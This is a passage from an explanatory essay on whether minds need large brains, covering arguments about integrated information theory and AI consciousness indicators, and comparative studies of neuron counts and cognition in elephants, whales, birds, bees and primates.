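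A purely feedforward network, in which signals travel only from input to output, has a φ of zero. Its first layer affects the later layers, but nothing in the network affects the first layer, so the network can always be divided without losing integrated information. This is true however many neurons it has, whereas two neurons that act on each other can have a φ above zero. Defenders of integrated information theory often cite the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons in largely separate circuits and seems to contribute little to experience.

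A transformer is feedforward within a single pass, whatever its parameter count. Strictly, though, φ is a property of physical objects rather than programs, so an AI model's φ depends on the wiring of the chips that run it. Two computers could run the same model and give the same answers but have different values of φ.

### A small network and its larger twin

Doerig and colleagues base an objection on the zero score. A recurrent network of ten neurons that runs for 1,000 steps has a feedforward equivalent with 10,000 neurons. The feedforward network contains a separate copy of the ten neurons for every step, and each copy sends its output forward to the next instead of back to itself. Both networks give the same outputs for the same inputs, but under integrated information theory only the recurrent one can be conscious.

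Engineers could also do the reverse, inserting a device with a very high φ into a feedforward network and adding layers that undo its effect on the signals. The network's behaviour would stay the same while its φ rose from zero to any value they chose. Doerig and colleagues argue that, with a suitable device, a system could report seeing a cat while, according to the theory, it was smelling ham.

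Doerig and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma. Scientists learn who is conscious of what from reports and other behaviour, and the twins' reports and behaviour are identical. If the feedforward twin is conscious, the theory is false. If it isn't, no experiment could show this, and only someone who already accepts the theory has a reason to believe it. Recurrent processing theory faces the same dilemma. Doerig and colleagues exempt workspace and higher-order theories, because those describe functions that a feedforward network could also carry out. For example, a feedforward workspace can copy its contents from layer to layer, where other processes can read them.

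The twin has a fixed number of layers, so it can match the original for only a limited number of steps, and a longer conversation needs a bigger twin. This limit doesn't answer the objection to the theory, since every actual experiment ends. But it does help explain why brains have loops, which Doerig and colleagues suggest is because brains have to fit inside a skull.

Supporters of the theory accept the mathematics. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi had already stated in 2014 that a feedforward system could behave exactly like a conscious one and experience nothing. Supporters take this to show that behaviour is a poor guide to experience. The first published reply, *A reply to "the unfolding argument"* (Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun, 2020), calls in its subtitle for a science "beyond functionalism/behaviorism".

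Another reply is that the argument applies too broadly. Block's lookup table could also match a person's answers without a workspace or higher-order thoughts, so if only inputs and outputs count as evidence, nobody could test workspace or higher-order theories either. Researchers would do better to establish a theory in humans, using brain recordings and reports, before applying it to strange machines. *C-Wars* (Ganesh, 2020) discusses a generalised version, the "substitution argument", which its inventors used against all existing theories of consciousness.

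Herzog, Schurger and Doerig argue in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (2022) that integrated information theory undermines itself. If φ, the theory's measure of consciousness, can change without any change in what people report, then consciousness has no effect on the reports. But the theory's starting points come from what people report about their experience, so its proponents would have no grounds for trusting those reports.

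This last objection seems the hardest to answer. The argument as a whole removes most of the ways of finding out whether φ is relevant to experience, though it doesn't prove that φ is irrelevant. Physicians already use an approximate measure related to φ that is low in coma and high in wakefulness, and Doerig and colleagues can accept its success as a correlation that holds in human brains.

Someone who accepts integrated information theory should say that both twins are sapient but only the small one feels anything. The large twin, made by copying, goes through the same intermediate steps as the small one, one layer at a time, whereas Block's machine looks its answers up in a list. If the small network represents a reason, finds a flaw in it and changes course, so does the large one.

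### The conscious grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different problem in 2014. An XOR gate is a simple component that switches on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Aaronson showed that a grid of these gates, each connected to its neighbours, can have any φ, however high, if the grid is large enough. Integrated information theory therefore implies that such a grid could be more conscious than a human being, even though it would do nothing that anyone would call thinking.

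As Doerig and colleagues note, Tononi agreed with the calculation and accepted its consequence in a reply titled *Why Scott Should Stare at a Blank Wall and Reconsider*. He argued that a blank wall still gives a rich experience of space, and that the parts of the cortex that plausibly support that experience are wired rather like grids. *Why does time feel the way it does?* uses a grid with one-way connections, within a larger system, to account for the feeling that time flows.

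The more weight one gives to the intuition that a grid feels nothing, the more this looks like a refutation of integrated information theory rather than a bold prediction. The theory sets no threshold for a mind, but size still matters because, with the right wiring, more units can mean more consciousness. But φ has little to do with sapience, since a grid can have high φ and still be unable to represent a reason.

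### Networks of a few neurons

Very small systems are a problem for more theories than the large grid is. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) took several proposed marks of consciousness and, for each one, built the smallest network that has it.

| Proposed mark of consciousness | A network that has it |
|---|---|
| Recurrence | Two neurons connected to each other |
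| A loop between perception and action | A thermostat, modelled as two neurons |
| Synchronised activity | Three interconnected neurons |
| Competition that settles into a stable state | Seven neurons |
| Complexity, as Tononi and Gerald Edelman defined it in 1998 | Nine neurons in three weakly linked clusters |

If any of these marks were sufficient for consciousness, the network with that mark would be conscious. Herzog and colleagues assume that none of the marks is sufficient.

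A defender of a theory of consciousness can add a further requirement, but the obvious candidates don't help much. Adding attention takes only one more input from a few extra cells. Requiring cognition doesn't help much either, because a pocket calculator finds the square root of two faster than most people and is presumably not conscious. Requiring a large number of neurons also doesn't seem to help. Herzog and colleagues see no reason why ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its two neighbours, should be any more conscious than a line of three.

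The example of the line shows that a large number of neurons isn't enough by itself for consciousness. It doesn't settle the minimum-size claim, which is that consciousness needs both the right wiring and a large number of neurons. Herzog and colleagues regard size and complexity as obviously necessary, but they complain that nobody has specified how much is needed, by what measure, or why that amount makes the difference.

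Some theorists accept that these small networks are conscious. Lamme has suggested that each has a very faint consciousness. Herzog and colleagues ask whether connecting two conscious three-neuron networks would produce one mind, leave two, or create a new one for every loop in the combined network. Integrated information theory does have a rule for this case, which is that only the system with the highest φ counts as conscious.

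Workspace theorists have another reply to the objection that very small networks could meet their criteria. Dehaene and Naccache require self-monitoring as well as global availability before they would call a machine conscious, and a system that models its own abilities, errors and knowledge needs enough capacity to hold that model. Herzog and colleagues think that higher-order theories face the same problem as the rest. One neuron can register the state of another, but a handful of neurons has too few states for a rich self-representation. Theories of self-monitoring may therefore imply a minimum size without specifying one. That minimum would depend on what the mind has to represent, and could be far below the size of a human brain.

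### The United States

At the other extreme, Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, asks whether a nation could have experiences of its own, in addition to those of its citizens. Materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Materialists think brains produce consciousness because of how their matter is organised, and Schwitzgebel argues that the United States is organised in the ways they usually cite.

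Schwitzgebel's argument begins with two imaginary alien species. "Supersquids" have brains spread across a thousand detachable limbs, which stay in contact by light signals while they roam the sea. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths, but ten million insects do the work of their neurons. Antheads enjoy Shakespeare's plays, although no single insect knows anything about Shakespeare. Both species talk and philosophise as people do, and Schwitzgebel thinks it would be prejudice to deny them consciousness because the parts of their brains are separate or are themselves alive. Most materialists also accept that rabbits are conscious, which implies that a conscious being needn't be clever.

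Schwitzgebel then estimates how much information Americans exchange. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. The United States has about 300 million people, and an eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. Much of what Americans see results from other people's actions, and counting just 1/300 of that stimulation as connections between people gives about 100 trillion, as many as in a brain. The country also pursues goals, responds to threats, monitors itself, for example through a census, and steers its army around obstacles such as mountains.

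One way to deny that a nation could be conscious is to say that a conscious being can't have other conscious beings as parts. Tononi's theory implies this, since when one system contains another, only the one with the higher φ (a measure of integrated information) can be conscious. Schwitzgebel points out that, oddly, if an election ever integrated enough information, a single extra voter could push the nation's φ above that of each citizen, and every voter would lose consciousness without noticing or behaving any differently. He also doesn't see why Tononi should find group minds absurd while allowing that a photodiode, a simple light sensor, might have one bit of consciousness.

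Other philosophers answered in correspondence or in print. Daniel Dennett thought that calling the nation conscious would mislead people into imagining something too much like themselves. David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the nation's abilities come mostly from its people's abilities and only slightly from how they are connected. In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, Kammerer (2015) proposed a principle to exclude such cases. Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle looks ad hoc, may not exclude all existing groups, and makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members.

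Chalmers's suggestion is especially strong when the question is sapience. A legislature can repeal a law because the reasons for it turned out to be bad, but individual legislators understand those reasons and do most of the judging. An anthead's insects understand nothing, so its judging must come from how they are organised. Schwitzgebel's argument is hardest to answer for people who describe the required architecture loosely, as plenty of information exchange with some self-monitoring. They have to accept that a nation is conscious or say more exactly what it lacks.

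### The Cogitate experiment

For a long time, each camp mostly ran its own experiments on which structure matters for consciousness. Mudrik (2025) reports that one could predict which theory a study would support from its methods alone, without knowing its results. The Cogitate consortium tried to avoid this by getting rival theorists to agree on a test in advance. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reports the results. Supporters of both theories, including Dehaene and Tononi, helped write the predictions and the criteria for failure, while neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

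The study had 256 participants. Brain scanners tracked blood flow in 120 of them and magnetic fields in 102, and the other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes, shown in three orientations for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. All the pictures were plainly visible, but most needed no response because participants were watching for a few particular targets.

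Supporters of integrated information theory expected the back of the cortex to hold the contents of experience, and its areas to stay synchronized, for as long as a picture was visible. Workspace theorists expected the prefrontal cortex to carry information about the picture, with one burst of activity when it appeared and another when it vanished.

A computer could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using electrodes at the back of the brain, and about 70% using prefrontal electrodes. It could read a face's orientation only from the electrodes at the back, even though participants could clearly see which way the face was turned. Activity at 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back tracked how long the picture lasted, which fits integrated information theory, but the sustained synchrony that theory predicts didn't appear. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the pair of bursts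 that workspace theory predicts. An exploratory analysis found brief links between the visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, which suits workspace theory better, though only 12 electrodes covered the earliest visual areas.

Both theories therefore failed on a central prediction. The result also counts against higher-order theories that place the contents of vision in the prefrontal cortex, because they made the same prediction as workspace theory. But the experiment tested where the mechanism is in the human brain, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could place it elsewhere and keep the mathematical or computational core. The experiment couldn't test whether a mind needs a workspace or a high φ, because every participant presumably had both. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues,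 2026) describes plans to test the two theories in monkeys and mice, which will at least extend the evidence to smaller brains.

### Checklists for AI

No theory of consciousness was clearly ahead, so Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew on several. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes how, in 2023, they derived 14 "indicators" of consciousness for AI systems from recurrent processing, workspace, higher-order and attention schema theories, and from predictive processing, which holds that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects its mistakes. They concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. In a 2025 update, they set out the method more formally and argued that it could cover theories that deny consciousness is a matter of computation, such as integrated information theory.

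The indicators of consciousness concern how a system is organised. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) gives two examples: whether a system shares information between its modules in a coordinated way, and whether it maintains a model of its own attention. The underlying theories set no minimum number of neurons or parameters, so they give no basis for an indicator that depends directly on size. Workspace theory even requires the workspace to have limited capacity. Some indicators may still depend on size indirectly, since several specialised modules and a model of attention need more than a handful of units.

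An engineer could presumably build a small program with crude versions of many of the indicators, as in the small network argument. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) explains that the update allows for this by treating each indicator as evidence that raises or lowers the probability of consciousness, rather than as proof.

Dehaene and Naccache think Claude now shows many of the indicators. They also list what it lacks, including a body, lasting memories of its conversations, and brain-like activity that continues without input. Adding parameters alone would not provide any of these.

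## Brain size, neuron counts and ability across animal species

Theories of consciousness don't include a minimum neuron count for a mind, but comparing animals might help to establish one. Nervous systems range from 302 neurons in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* to 257 billion in the African elephant. If size mattered most, animals with more neurons should generally be more intelligent.

Most of the counts below come from a method that Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published in 2005. The chimpanzee's total is an estimate that assumes people have about three times as many neurons. The raven's figures come from a 2016 survey of 28 bird species by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, and the honeybee's are the ones insect researchers usually give.

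| Species | Brain mass | Total neurons | Cortical or pallial neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | about 29 billion | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Northern minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion (an older count gave 12.8 billion) |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 g (mean of ten) | no count | 37 billion (disputed) |
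| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Honeybee | 0.001 g | just under 1 million | no cortex; about 340,000 in the mushroom bodies, which handle learning |

The elephant comes first by mass and by total neurons. Humans come first by cortical neurons, unless the pilot whale figure is right.

### Why most of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum

Mammals typically have about four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, because the cerebellum consists mostly of tiny, tightly packed granule cells. But *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that one adult male elephant had 97.5% of its neurons in the cerebellum, a far more extreme imbalance, although the cerebellum made up only a quarter of the brain's mass. The cortex had about as many neurons as expected from the elephant's relatives, so the cerebellum must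 have gained neurons.

They suspect that the trunk explains the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons. It has no bones or joints, so it can bend in any direction, and the elephant constantly explores its surroundings with the sensitive tip. Controlling it must take a great deal of sensory and motor processing. The elephant's very low-pitched calls seem a less likely explanation, because echolocating bats also have unusual calls but don't have extra cerebellar neurons.

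The minke whale has no trunk, but 94% of its neurons are in the cerebellum. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues suggest that the whale needs these neurons to process the sounds it uses to navigate, though they add the same caution about bats. This explanation and the one based on the trunk are both guesses.

The elephant also led to a change in the theory that neuron counts explain intelligence. Herculano-Houzel had proposed that ability depends on the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, which implies that elephants should be far more able than people. She and her colleagues now attribute ability mainly to neurons in the cortex, and think that the elephant's surplus cerebellar neurons serve movement and sensation. This is reasonable, but they made the change after seeing the data, and it implies that the location of neurons matters as well as their total number.

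### How many cortical neurons does a whale have?

If pilot whales really have 37 billion cortical neurons, the number of cortical neurons can't explain why people are cleverer than whales. The figure comes from stereology, which estimates a total from small samples spread through an organ. According to *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, researchers took one hemisphere from each of ten whales killed by hunters in the Faroe Islands and cut it into slabs a centimetre thick. They took small bars of cortex from the slabs at regular intervals from a random starting point, so every part had an equal chance of selection. They cut a thin section from each bar and counted the neurons inside imaginary boxes of known size.

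They counted an average of 198 neurons per whale, which gave a density of about 31 million neurons per cubic centimetre. Multiplied by 1,209 cubic centimetres of cortex, that came to 37 billion neurons, so each neuron counted represented almost 190 million. They called this almost twice the human number because they compared it with a stereological human count of about 20 billion. It is more than twice the 16 billion in the table.

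The rival method, the isotropic fractionator, destroys the tissue. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues cut the right half of one male minke whale's brain into blocks, 148 of them from the cortex, and ground each block in detergent. This breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei intact, and since each cell has one nucleus, the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. Shaking the liquid spreads the nuclei evenly, so a few drops can represent the whole block. A dye makes every nucleus glow, and an antibody marks the ones that belong to neurons. The team added up the counts from the cortical blocks and doubled the total to cover both halves, which gave 3.2 billion cortical neurons. In 2007, Eriksen and Pakkenberg had used stereology on the same species and got 12.8 billion.

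The two minke whale studies found similar numbers of non-neuronal cells, so the dispute is mainly about neuron density. The pilot whale figure implies about 31,000 neurons per milligram of grey matter (the part of the cortex that contains most of its neurons), while the new minke whale figure is about 2,400.

Undersampling, which Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues blame for the discrepancy, can't be the whole explanation. Eriksen and Pakkenberg looked at only 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 sections and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one per box. But counting about 200 neurons at random gives an error of around 7%, not 300%. Oversampling dense regions would inflate the total, but even the densest block of grey matter in the new study had only 4,510 neurons per milligram, and the 2007 total implies an average of over 11,000.

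The fractionator could be wrong instead, if the antibody failed to mark many of the neurons. The missing 9.6 billion would then be among the 133 billion cells that the team classed as non-neuronal, too small a share for the agreement about non-neuronal cells to rule this out. But the antibody marked 54 billion neurons in the same whale's cerebellum, and a formula fitted to other non-primate mammals predicted 3.4 billion neurons for a cortex of this mass. The lower figure is more likely to be right, though nobody has fully explained how the higher one came about.

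Half of one minke whale's brain is weak evidence about whales in general, because it can't show whether the animal was typical or whether the two halves of its brain differed. But individuals of a species usually differ by 20 to 50%, far less than the fourfold gap between the two counts. The difference between species matters more. The minke and pilot whale lineages separated about 30 million years ago, and the low figure for pilot whales is still a prediction from the team's formula, which gives about 3.5 billion neurons for a brain of the ten whales' average mass. An independent count would also help, since Herculano-Houzel co-invented the fractionator and is the best-known advocate of neuron counts.

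If the high count is correct, the pilot whale is a good candidate for an animal with many neurons but an architecture poorly suited to intelligence. Its cortex has little or none of layer IV, which receives much of the sensory input in land mammals. If the low count is correct, there is no large surplus of neurons to explain. Whales' brains may be large partly to produce heat. Paul Manger has argued that they grew in response to cooling oceans, and every cortical neuron in a minke whale contains a protein linked to heat production. The low count would remove a counterexample to the neuron-count theory, but it would add little support while there is so little evidence about whales' reasoning.

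### Crows, parrots and primates

*The comparative science of "self-control"* (Beran, 2015) describes a 2014 study in which Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food from an opaque tube through one of its open ends. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal had to go round to an end instead of grabbing at the food it could see. In the other task, an experimenter repeatedly hid food under the same cup, then moved it to a different cup while the animal watched. Animals that searched under the old cup failed. The species with the largest brains did best, and brain size relative to body size had no significant effect across the whole group. But 23 of the species were primates and only seven were birds.

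Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to three more bird species. Five ravens got all ten trials right, matching the chimpanzees. Ten jackdaws averaged 97% and ten New Caledonian crows 92%, compared with 95% for bonobos and 94% for gorillas. A jackdaw's brain is about 5 cubic centimetres, and a gorilla's is about 490.

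Two species that both score 100% on a test may still differ greatly in ability. But *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also do about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on a broader set of physical and social problems.

Kabadayi and colleagues suggested that neuron counts might explain the birds' success, and Olkowicz and colleagues published such counts the same year. Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, and a larger share of those neurons are in the pallium, the region that matters for cognition. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* uses their data to calculate that parrots have 1.6 pallial neurons per cerebellar neuron and songbirds about one, while mammals have only 0.26 cortical neurons per cerebellar neuron. *Bird brains* adds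 that small, closely packed neurons may communicate faster.

Even so, a jackdaw has only about half a billion pallial neurons, while a rhesus monkey has 1.7 billion cortical neurons and scored 80%. Counting neurons therefore reduces the gap between birds and primates but does not eliminate it.

Architecture might explain some of the remaining differences in ability, though it isn't obvious how. A crow's pallium lacks the layers of a mammal's cortex, but Gogola and colleagues describe crows and primates as having independently evolved similar circuits for working memory. Brains that look very different under a microscope can still be organised alike in the ways that matter for thinking.

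The cylinder task may also be a poor test. Kabadayi and colleagues' birds had been familiar with transparent surfaces since they were young. Four of MacLean's bird species improved over the ten trials, which suggests that they were learning about transparent plastic rather than acquiring self-restraint. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a better reward, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises the possibility that the cylinder task doesn't measure self-regulation properly. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a songbird with a much smaller brain than a raven's performed well.

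The cup task has problems too. Each animal had only one test trial, and New Caledonian crows do better at it if they have first learned to follow human hands. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, a 2025 reanalysis, found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance, and that brain size predicted scores only among them. It treats this kind of inhibition as unique to monkeys and apes. The sample included few bird species, so the birds' failure to beat chance is weak evidence that they lack it, but the result still counts against any general law linking brain size to self-control.

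The research group AI Impacts compared the behaviour of wild birds and primates with similar neuron counts. It paired a squirrel monkey with a macaw (3.2 and 3.1 billion neurons) and an owl monkey with a grey parrot (1.5 and 1.6 billion). It asked 83 people, mostly online workers with no expertise in animals, to rate anonymous descriptions of the animals' behaviour. The main analysis used 77 responses. The raters judged the two animals with more neurons more intelligent overall, but didn't consistently favour birds or primates.

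Nearly all of this advantage came from tool use, where the larger-brained animals scored about 3.6 points higher on a ten-point scale. The researchers found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools and counted this as an absence of tool use, although grey parrots do use tools in captivity. The owl monkey outscored the macaw on navigation and choice of shelter. The matching is also questionable, because a parrot has a larger share of its neurons in the pallium than a monkey has in its cortex. If those are the neurons that matter for ability, the birds should have outscored the monkeys.

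Differences in body, senses and temperament complicate every comparison of this kind. Ferrets don't use their paws for complicated handling, so a puzzle box might make them seem less intelligent than they are. A visual task puts an animal that relies mainly on smell at a disadvantage. Owl monkeys and grey parrots are wary of unfamiliar objects, so they have fewer chances to discover a tool. An animal can also fail because it isn't hungry or doesn't like the food.

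African grey parrots did better than macaws at waiting for preferred food in *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, even though a macaw closely related to those tested has about twice as many neurons as a grey parrot. Animals that often have to wait for food in the wild may find such tests easier, but this doesn't fully explain the parrots' results.

### Do neuron counts predict ability at all?

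In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys, and proposed that it shared key cognitive features with them. Kai Caspar and colleagues objected. Jensen and colleagues criticised that objection and called forebrain neuron counts the "best available brain-based proxy" for ability in birds and mammals. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) reply in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* that neuron counts are linked to ability, but that the link is too noisy to infer an animal's behaviour from.

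By their account, none of the 16 papers Jensen and colleagues cite for the link considered neuron counts directly. They know of only one study that used both actual neuron counts and statistics that account for how species are related. It found that birds with more neurons invent new ways of feeding in the wild more often, but both relative and absolute measures predicted this.

Comparing individuals of one species should help isolate the effect of brain size, because their brains have nearly the same architecture, but the results are mixed. Findings in guppies bred for larger brains support a link between brain size and ability, while findings in laboratory mice don't. In people, the link is moderate and differs between the sexes.

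Body size is a more serious problem. Caspar and colleagues calculate that it accounts for about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals, and about 90% among primates. They say even humans and ravens have roughly the number predicted from the body mass of related species. If larger bodies need more neurons to run them, some of the extra neurons may have nothing to do with intelligence. Male southern elephant seals are far bigger than females, and their brains weigh about 1,431 grams, compared with 899 grams for females.

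But they compare species on a logarithmic scale, where a twofold difference looks small. A gorilla usually weighs more than a person but has about half as many cortical neurons, so body mass can't fully account for the number of neurons in humans.

Caspar and colleagues had cited whales as animals with more cortical neurons than humans but no greater ability. They withdrew that argument after the new minke whale count. They still think neuron number is only one of many things that determine ability, and the evidence from jackdaws and grey parrots suggests they are right.

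### Bees and other tiny nervous systems

A person's cortex has about 17,000 times as many neurons as a honeybee's whole brain, yet honeybees can learn an abstract rule. In *The Concepts of 'Sameness' and 'Difference' in an Insect* (2001), Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to choose the option that matched a sample they had just encountered. Bees that learned the rule with colours applied it to patterns, and bees that learned it with smells applied it to colours.

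Bumblebees, which have similar brains, can also improve on behavior they observe. In *Bumblebees Show Cognitive Flexibility by Improving on an Observed Complex Behavior* (2017), Olli Loukola and colleagues let bees watch a trained bee move the farthest of three balls to a target for sugar water. The observers usually moved the nearest ball instead. Bumblebees don't roll balls for food in the wild, so this behavior is unlikely to be a fixed instinct.

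Bees can also tell small numbers apart, up to about four. Vera Vasas and Lars Chittka (2019) simulated how they might do it in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons to Estimate Numerosity*. A bee flies close to the items and inspects them one by one instead of taking in the whole display at once. Each item produces a similar change in what the bee sees, so the network only has to register the changes and keep a running total. Four model neurons were enough for this, though a real bee needs many more because it also has to steer its flight and process the raw image. The simulation shows that moving in the right way can greatly reduce the neural processing a task requires, and that a task that sounds intellectual can have a very simple solution.

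Fish can also learn flexibly. An archerfish shoots insects down with a jet of water, then turns towards the landing point in less than a tenth of a second. In *Learning and cognition in highspeed decision making*, Krause, Schulze and Schuster (2025) used a screen and automatic feeders to deliver food so that its landing point no longer followed the physics of falling objects. Adult fish learned the new rule and immediately applied it in situations they hadn't trained on. They could also learn a separate rule for each of two kinds of object. The training took months and covered only one skill, so the results are evidence of flexible learning and not of general intelligence.

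Learning needs very few neurons, since *C. elegans* has only 302 and can learn to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made it ill. It is much less clear how many neurons an animal needs to learn across unrelated domains, because most studies of bees still use flowers, patterns and sugar.

### Do animals know when they are unsure?

None of these tasks requires an animal to assess its own thinking. In *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember* (2001), Robert Hampton tried to test whether monkeys can. Two monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could take a memory test or decline it. Passing earned a peanut, failing earned nothing, and declining earned a less attractive pellet. On some trials they had to take the test. Both monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on those they were forced to take. They also usually declined when Hampton had shown them no picture at all. Since they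 chose before the test pictures appeared, they couldn't have been avoiding ones that looked difficult.

Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal (2007) ran a similar experiment in *Metacognition in the Rat*. Rats had to classify a noise as short or long, but could decline the test for a smaller, guaranteed reward. They declined more often when the length was close to the boundary between short and long, and were less accurate on those lengths when they had to answer. In *Honey Bees Selectively Avoid Difficult Choices* (2013), Clint Perry and Andrew Barron let bees leave a visual test instead of risking a bitter drink. The bees left more often when the test was hard.

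The rats' behavior has a simpler explanation. Over many trials, a rat can learn that noises of medium length seldom lead to a reward, just as it learns to give one response to short noises and the other to long ones. David Smith and colleagues showed in a 2008 simulation that such learning can produce the same pattern. Their simulated animal gives the "decline" option a small, constant appeal and chooses it whenever neither of the other responses appeals more, without ever representing its own uncertainty. Perry and Barron accept that simple learning of this kind might also explain their bees' behavior.

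The monkeys' behaviour is harder to explain this way, though they could be responding to a cue that accompanies forgetting, such as their own hesitation. Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace (2007) made the cue explanation less likely in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*. Their monkeys learned to bet tokens on whether they had answered a visual question correctly. When the task changed to a memory test, the monkeys kept betting sensibly without having to relearn how. If they were using a cue, it must have been common to both tasks, which comes close to a general sense of being unsure.

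Researchers have tested monkeys for metacognition in far more varied ways than bees, and equally thorough tests might find it in bees too. It is therefore too early to conclude that monkeys have metacognition and bees lack it because monkeys have more neurons. A basic confidence signal may not need a large brain, since a system that compares two options can use the difference between them as a measure of confidence.

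Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues tested something closer to sapience in *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (2025). Chimpanzees chose between two boxes after getting a clue about which held food. They then got a clue favouring the other box and could change their choice. They switched more readily when the new clue was stronger than the old one. They also switched when the experimenters undermined the original clue, for example by revealing that the rattling they had heard came from a stone. This looks like judging a reason and changing course, which is most of what sapience requires. Ravens have about a fifth as many pallial neurons as chimpanzees have cortical ones, so giving them the same test would show directly whether a much smaller brain can do this.

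## Whether humans differ from chimpanzees in brain capacity or in brain design

Humans have more than twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. A chimpanzee may drop a belief when the evidence for it turns out to be bad, but only humans write down their reasons, argue about them and build sciences from them. Some psychologists think greater brain capacity is enough to explain this difference in ability. Others think human brains also differ in design, and still others attribute the difference mostly to what people learn from one another.

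### More capacity everywhere

Cantlon and Piantadosi defend the capacity view in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). They define information capacity as the amount of information a mind can store and pass between its subsystems per unit of time. For example, someone following an argument has to hear the words, keep the premises in mind and compare them with what she already knows. Sharper hearing or better social instincts won't help much if the results don't reach memory and reasoning. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that genetic changes increased this capacity throughout the human brain, and that no new mental faculty was necessary.

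Capacity isn't quite the same as size, because better connections between existing neurons could also increase capacity. But Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute greater capacity to the number and density of cortical neurons, so their theory is in practice about size.

The view that humans differ from chimpanzees in brain capacity makes three predictions. One is that other animals should manage simple versions of every supposedly unique human ability, and they often do. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-step and two-step ways of opening a puzzle box by watching, though only children of three and four copied a three-step solution. A bonobo with much the same language experience as a two-year-old could tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water, but he had trouble with requests to hand over two different things.

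The theory also predicts that humans will do better on basic tests of learning and memory, where no special faculty could help. In one test, an animal finds food by picking the odd one out of three objects. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials on average to reach 90% accuracy, while chimpanzees needed 2,208 and monkeys 3,508. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. In another test, monkeys' memories faded about three times as fast as people's, and pigeons' about three times as fast as monkeys'.

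These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate inherited capacity. Unlike a chimpanzee, a four-year-old has had years of practice with words such as "different". Practice matters a lot in these tests. After a year of training at about 200 trials a week, chimpanzees could touch five briefly flashed numerals in the right order about as well as people who had only two sessions. With six numerals, chimpanzees scored 65% and people scored 80%.

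Nobody has measured information capacity directly across species, and Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that this is hard to do. Researchers infer it from scores on memory and learning tests, but a brain could also score higher by organising its memories better. When people and baboons had to reproduce a sequence of locations, people managed up to six and baboons three or four. The people also seemed to encode the distances between locations, a strategy the baboons may not have had. Cantlon and Piantadosi think greater capacity made that strategy possible, but a difference in design could have produced the same scores.

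### A rule that takes several items to see

The boldest prediction is that a small increase in capacity can produce a new kind of ability. For example, given the sequence ABAB, a learner that can hold only two items sees AB, and one that can hold three sees ABA. Only a learner that can hold all four items can see that the pair repeats.

Cantlon and Piantadosi generalised the point with a computer model that looks for the shortest description of a sequence. It builds descriptions from a few operations, such as "pair" and "repeat". For ABBABBABB, it can pair B with B, pair A with the result, and repeat that three times. If every letter, number and operation counts as one symbol, this rule takes seven symbols, while listing the sequence takes nine. The rule also predicts how the sequence continues. For ABBABB, the rule repeats only twice but still takes seven symbols, while the list takes six,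 so a learner does better to memorise the sequence.

In a comparison of all possible sequences with their shortest descriptions, rules generally became useful only when the learner could hold more than four or five items. With less capacity, even an ideal learner would memorise everything instead of generalising. An analogy such as "dog is to doghouse as bird is to birdhouse" also has four parts. If apes can't hold four related items at once, they won't be able to grasp analogies, however well they understand each part.

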